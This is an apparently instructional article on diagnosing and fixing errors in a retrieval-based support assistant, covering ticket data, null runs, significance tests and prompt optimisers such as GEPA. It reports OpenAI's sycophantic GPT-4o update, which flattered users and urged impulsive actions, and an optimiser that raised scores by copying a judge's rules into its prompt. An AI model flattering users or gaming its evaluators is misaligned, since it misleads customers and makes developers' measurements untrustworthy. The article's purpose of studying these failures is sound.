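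A closed support ticket may not mean that anyone solved the problem. Jiang and colleagues analysed 2,211 ticket threads at Argonne and found that 18% of those marked complete were unresolved. Another 319 were resolved but never marked complete. A company that used ticket status to judge its assistant's handovers would therefore count some unresolved problems as solved and some solved problems as unresolved.

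### When ratings become the goal

Despite these biases, a thumbs-down is a reasonable way to choose answers for an employee to check. Training or selecting a model for high ratings is riskier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model.

The update, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

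Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users seemed to like it. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

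The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured success partly by the same ratings used in training. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

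The episode doesn't show how much of the harm came from ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But the appliance company would have the same incentive problem. A customer on day 20 will prefer "yes, you can return it" to "your 14 days have ended", and a model trained on that preference would learn to give the wrong answer. A later signal, such as whether the shop accepted the return, would be a better measure.

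### Turning reports into tests

When a customer reports a wrong answer, an employee should first confirm the error from the trace and write down the right answer. The question can then become a permanent test. Grouping similar questions first helps, because many reports may have one cause. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,229 AskALCF conversations, which began with 927 different questions, the most common of which came up 33 times. The five largest groups of questions with a suspected fault accounted for 106 conversations, so correcting the answers to a few common questions could help many people.

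OpenAI tests new models on the prompts from the user-reported ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier. It measures how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Suppose a customer reported the "30 days" reply, and a new model correctly answers "14 days" but adds an invented rule that the machine must be in its original box. This answer counts as an error on the first measure but not on the second.

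The two measures can improve by different amounts. In its July 2026 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations but repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Publishing only the second result would have overstated the improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

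A test made from an old model's errors can favour the new model, because it includes questions the old model got wrong but leaves out those that only the new model gets wrong. So the company also needs to replay ordinary questions, as described earlier.

Jiang and colleagues built their test questions from all AskALCF traffic, reducing 2,320 user messages to 1,512 distinct questions. An agent then drafted reference answers using only sources it had opened, and a person accepted, edited or rejected each one. A model can also write test questions from the documents, but these will mostly be questions the documents answer, so they can't reveal a missing page.

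The company should use some of its questions to develop repairs and keep the rest for the final test. Using the same questions for both can make the test results misleading. In Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when their program for improving prompts could see the test examples and 73.4% when it couldn't.

### Null runs

The simplest test of a repair, asking the reported questions again and counting the right answers, exaggerates the improvement. Suppose customers reported wrong answers to 200 questions, and the assistant gets each one wrong half the time. If the company asks them all again without changing anything, it will get about 100 right answers, so a useless repair would seem to work on half of the questions.

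A null run, which repeats the test with the unchanged system, prevents this mistake. If the unchanged system gets 100 questions right in the null run and the repaired system gets 120, the repair accounts for about 20 of the right answers, not all 120.

Null runs also show how much individual answers vary. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests without an edit, about a quarter of the responses changed. In one run, 27 of 188 results changed, but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points because 15 changed in one direction and 12 in the other. Jiang and colleagues accept a repair only if its effect is larger than both kinds of variation.

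Mitra and Mahmud give names to these changes. A recovery is a question that was wrong before an edit and right after it, and a regression is the reverse. With *R* recoveries and *G* regressions:

net change = *R* − *G*

churn = *R* + *G*

In one test on 49 legal questions, the net score could change by only one question while 13 to 17 individual results changed. Some of these changes were probably random. An average can't show that an edit corrected the answer about coffee machines but broke the one about kettles, so the company should check each regression.

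The counts also allow a simple significance test. Suppose the appliance company runs 200 test questions through the current prompt and an edited one. Twelve are right only with the edit, and five are right only without it. If the edit made no difference, each of these 17 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is:

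2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 0.14

C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 questions from 17. Chance alone would produce such a result about one time in seven, so the gain of 3.5 percentage points is weak evidence of a real improvement. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 10 and the probability would be about 2%.

The null run should happen at about the same time as the run with the edit. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found that scores for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by about 0.007 on one day but drifted by 0.028 between days. During an outage, a service relaying their requests also switched models without notice. The company can detect such a switch by checking the name of the responding model in each trace.

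### Correcting the documents

If the diagnosis shows that no document contains the answer, someone who knows the policy has to write one. If a document is outdated, someone has to update it and remove the old version from the index so that the search can't return it.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a new page would help AskALCF. Their diagnosis had found that the collection lacked information on five tools, which it needed to answer questions about AI coding assistants. They drafted a page, and the person responsible for that content approved it. They gave the page directly to the model along with the usual passages and measured how much of the needed information its answers used. The score rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 0.060, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement.

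The result shows the most the page could help, because the model always received it, while in live use the search would have to find it first. The evidence is also limited, since the page could answer only four of the 68 test questions. Even with the page, the score was low, perhaps partly because it counted only matching text and would miss a fact stated in different words.

In another offline test with the new page in the collection, answers to the four questions became more complete. With one model, completeness rose from 0.118 to 0.299, compared with 0.127 in the null run, which included no repair. Answers to the other 64 questions changed little. Correctness also rose, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim this as an improvement because correctness changed by 0.072 in one model's null run.

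After the appliance company adds a clause on opened goods, it should run the original question through the whole live system and check that the new chunk reaches the model. It should also ask about unopened goods, in case the assistant now gives those customers the shorter period. If a canary question relied on the clause being missing, the company has to replace that question, since the assistant should now answer it.

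### Correcting the search

Repairing search may matter more than adding new pages, because most of the facts missing from AskALCF's retrieved text were already in its collection. But search repairs also have the least evidence to support them. Jiang and colleagues designed a test of a search repair but haven't run it.

In the coffee-machine trace, the search ranked the right chunk ninth and the reranker left it out. The company could pass more chunks to the model, adjust the reranker, or add words that customers use, such as "opened" and "unsealed", to the chunk's heading. It can compare these repairs without generating answers. For each test question, an employee marks the chunk that contains the answer, and a program counts how often that chunk reaches the model.

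Suppose the right chunk reaches the model for 246 of 300 questions (82%) when the reranker passes on four chunks, and for 264 (88%) when it passes on eight. The company still has to check the final answers, because the four extra chunks could cause wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Similarly, if the new heading on returns-07 makes it rank high for every question about opening a machine, it may displace the instructions for opening the water tank.

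### Correcting the prompt

The AskALCF assistant often asked for more details even though the retrieved text was sufficient, and this was its most common prompt fault. Jiang and colleagues edited the prompt to discourage these questions and tested the new prompt on 288 questions with two models. They kept the retrieved passages the same throughout, so differences in retrieval couldn't affect the result.

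| | Claude Opus 4.8: first run | Null run | Edited prompt | GPT-5.6: first run | Null run | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Should have asked but didn't | 3 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| Neither | 140 | 156 | 178 | 204 | 203 | 227 |

The edit removed about 27 of Claude Opus 4.8's clarifying questions. The model asked 44 fewer with the new prompt than in the first run, but 17 of those also disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with the old prompt (the null run). With GPT-5.6, the null run hardly differed from the first, and the edit removed about 31.

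The edit also made both models more likely to answer when they should have asked which system the user meant. Together, they asked 58 fewer clarifying questions than in the null runs and failed to ask a needed one in 12 more cases. The count doesn't show how many of the 58 were unnecessary, but even if all of them were, the edit would be worthwhile only if a missing question did less than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary one. For the appliance company, an unnecessary question makes the customer send one more message, but a missing one could lead the assistant to give the wrong returns deadline. The company could therefore let the assistant skip clarifying questions about products but not about returns.

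The prompt edit also changed answers it shouldn't have affected, so part of its effect may have come from changing the prompt at all rather than from the new instruction. To check this, the researchers would need to test a placebo, such as an edit of similar length with no relevant instruction.

All these AskALCF experiments were offline tests on saved questions, so they don't show how the repairs would work for real users. Each was also done only once, and a null run doesn't replace repeating the whole test.

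### Automatic prompt optimisers

A company can also have a program edit its prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that uses a language model to learn from an assistant's mistakes. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the assistant on a few training questions and save the traces.
2. Score the answers and record in words what was wrong with them.
3. Give a language model the current prompt of one component, such as the query rewriter, with the traces, scores and comments, and have it write a better prompt.
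4. Run the assistant with the new prompt on the same questions, and discard the prompt if the score doesn't improve.
5. Score the remaining versions on a separate validation set and choose one to edit next.

To choose which prompt version to edit, GEPA takes those with the best score on at least one validation question and picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more questions. One version might be best on questions about returns and another on questions about delivery, and both could contain useful instructions. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimiser always edited the version with the highest average. At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest validation average.

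Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain was on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, from 38 to 69. One of GEPA's rewritten prompts included an instruction to search for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. A better prompt can therefore fix a search fault. The comments in step 2 can also come from people, so the company could use its employees' notes on reported answers.

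#### Whether the gains replicate

Later studies found smaller and less reliable gains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six other optimisers on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored worse than the original. On three of the tasks, the average change was slightly negative. On the fourth, all six optimisers improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. That task required a structured format that the model could produce but didn't use by default.

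Zhang and colleagues blame much of the failure on having only 20 training questions, too few to tell a good prompt from a lucky one. Suppose a company tests 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 20 questions. If the results vary independently, there is about a 76% chance that the best prompt will get at least 19 right. The company would then expect at least 95% accuracy from a prompt whose true accuracy is 80%.

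As a small test before any optimisation, they suggest writing 10 to 20 prompts, scoring them on 20 new questions, and continuing only if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. This rule classified their four tasks correctly, but they derived it from those same tasks. It also uses the best of 10 to 20 scores, each based on only 20 questions, so a prompt could easily pass by luck.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test GEPA, but *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) did. It used GEPA on an agent that writes research reports, which were scored for correct answers and accurate citations. On the 24 validation tasks, the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, about two fifths as much. Two further runs of the optimiser also produced significant gains, so the improvement was real.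 But scores fell on 147 of the 500 tasks and rose on 287.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to the training questions. These answers did not improve its score, even when the researchers asked the same questions again. In a support assistant, such answers could do harm, because if an optimiser copies "opened goods: 14 days" into the prompt, nobody will think to update that copy when the company's policy changes.

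The kind of feedback also mattered. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the separate comments on each aspect of an answer with a single score, the optimised prompts did worse than the original on new topics. A thumbs-down gives even less information than a score, so the company has good reason to ask customers what was wrong.

An optimiser can also raise the judge's scores without improving the answers. Yang and Li found that GEPA raised gpt-6's score on a financial task by 0.14, but they attribute about a quarter of this to the optimiser working out the judge's scoring rules and writing them into the prompt. GEPA made no measurable difference on the same task with another recent model, qwen3.8-flash. Their main tests used only 20 held-out questions, but a company should still use one judge to guide the optimiser and a different one for the final test. The gain that Lumer and colleagues found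 persisted with a judge from another model family.

Yang and Li conclude that better prompts can correct problems with format and instructions but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for a length limit that cuts off the answer. When they limited the model's output to 150 tokens, none of the six methods they tried helped. If the appliance company's assistant never receives the clause that gives the returns period, rewording the prompt won't help unless the new wording includes that clause.

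Results can also change with the model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, all six optimisers helped on one task with Claude Haiku, but only one still helped on that task with Amazon's Nova Lite. The company should therefore compare the optimised prompt with the original again whenever it changes models.

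An optimiser may be most useful as a source of ideas. Lumer and colleagues wrote their own version of GEPA's instructions, and that version achieved most of the gain. The appliance company could likewise keep the general rules from the winning prompt, delete any answers it contains, and test the shorter prompt against a null run.
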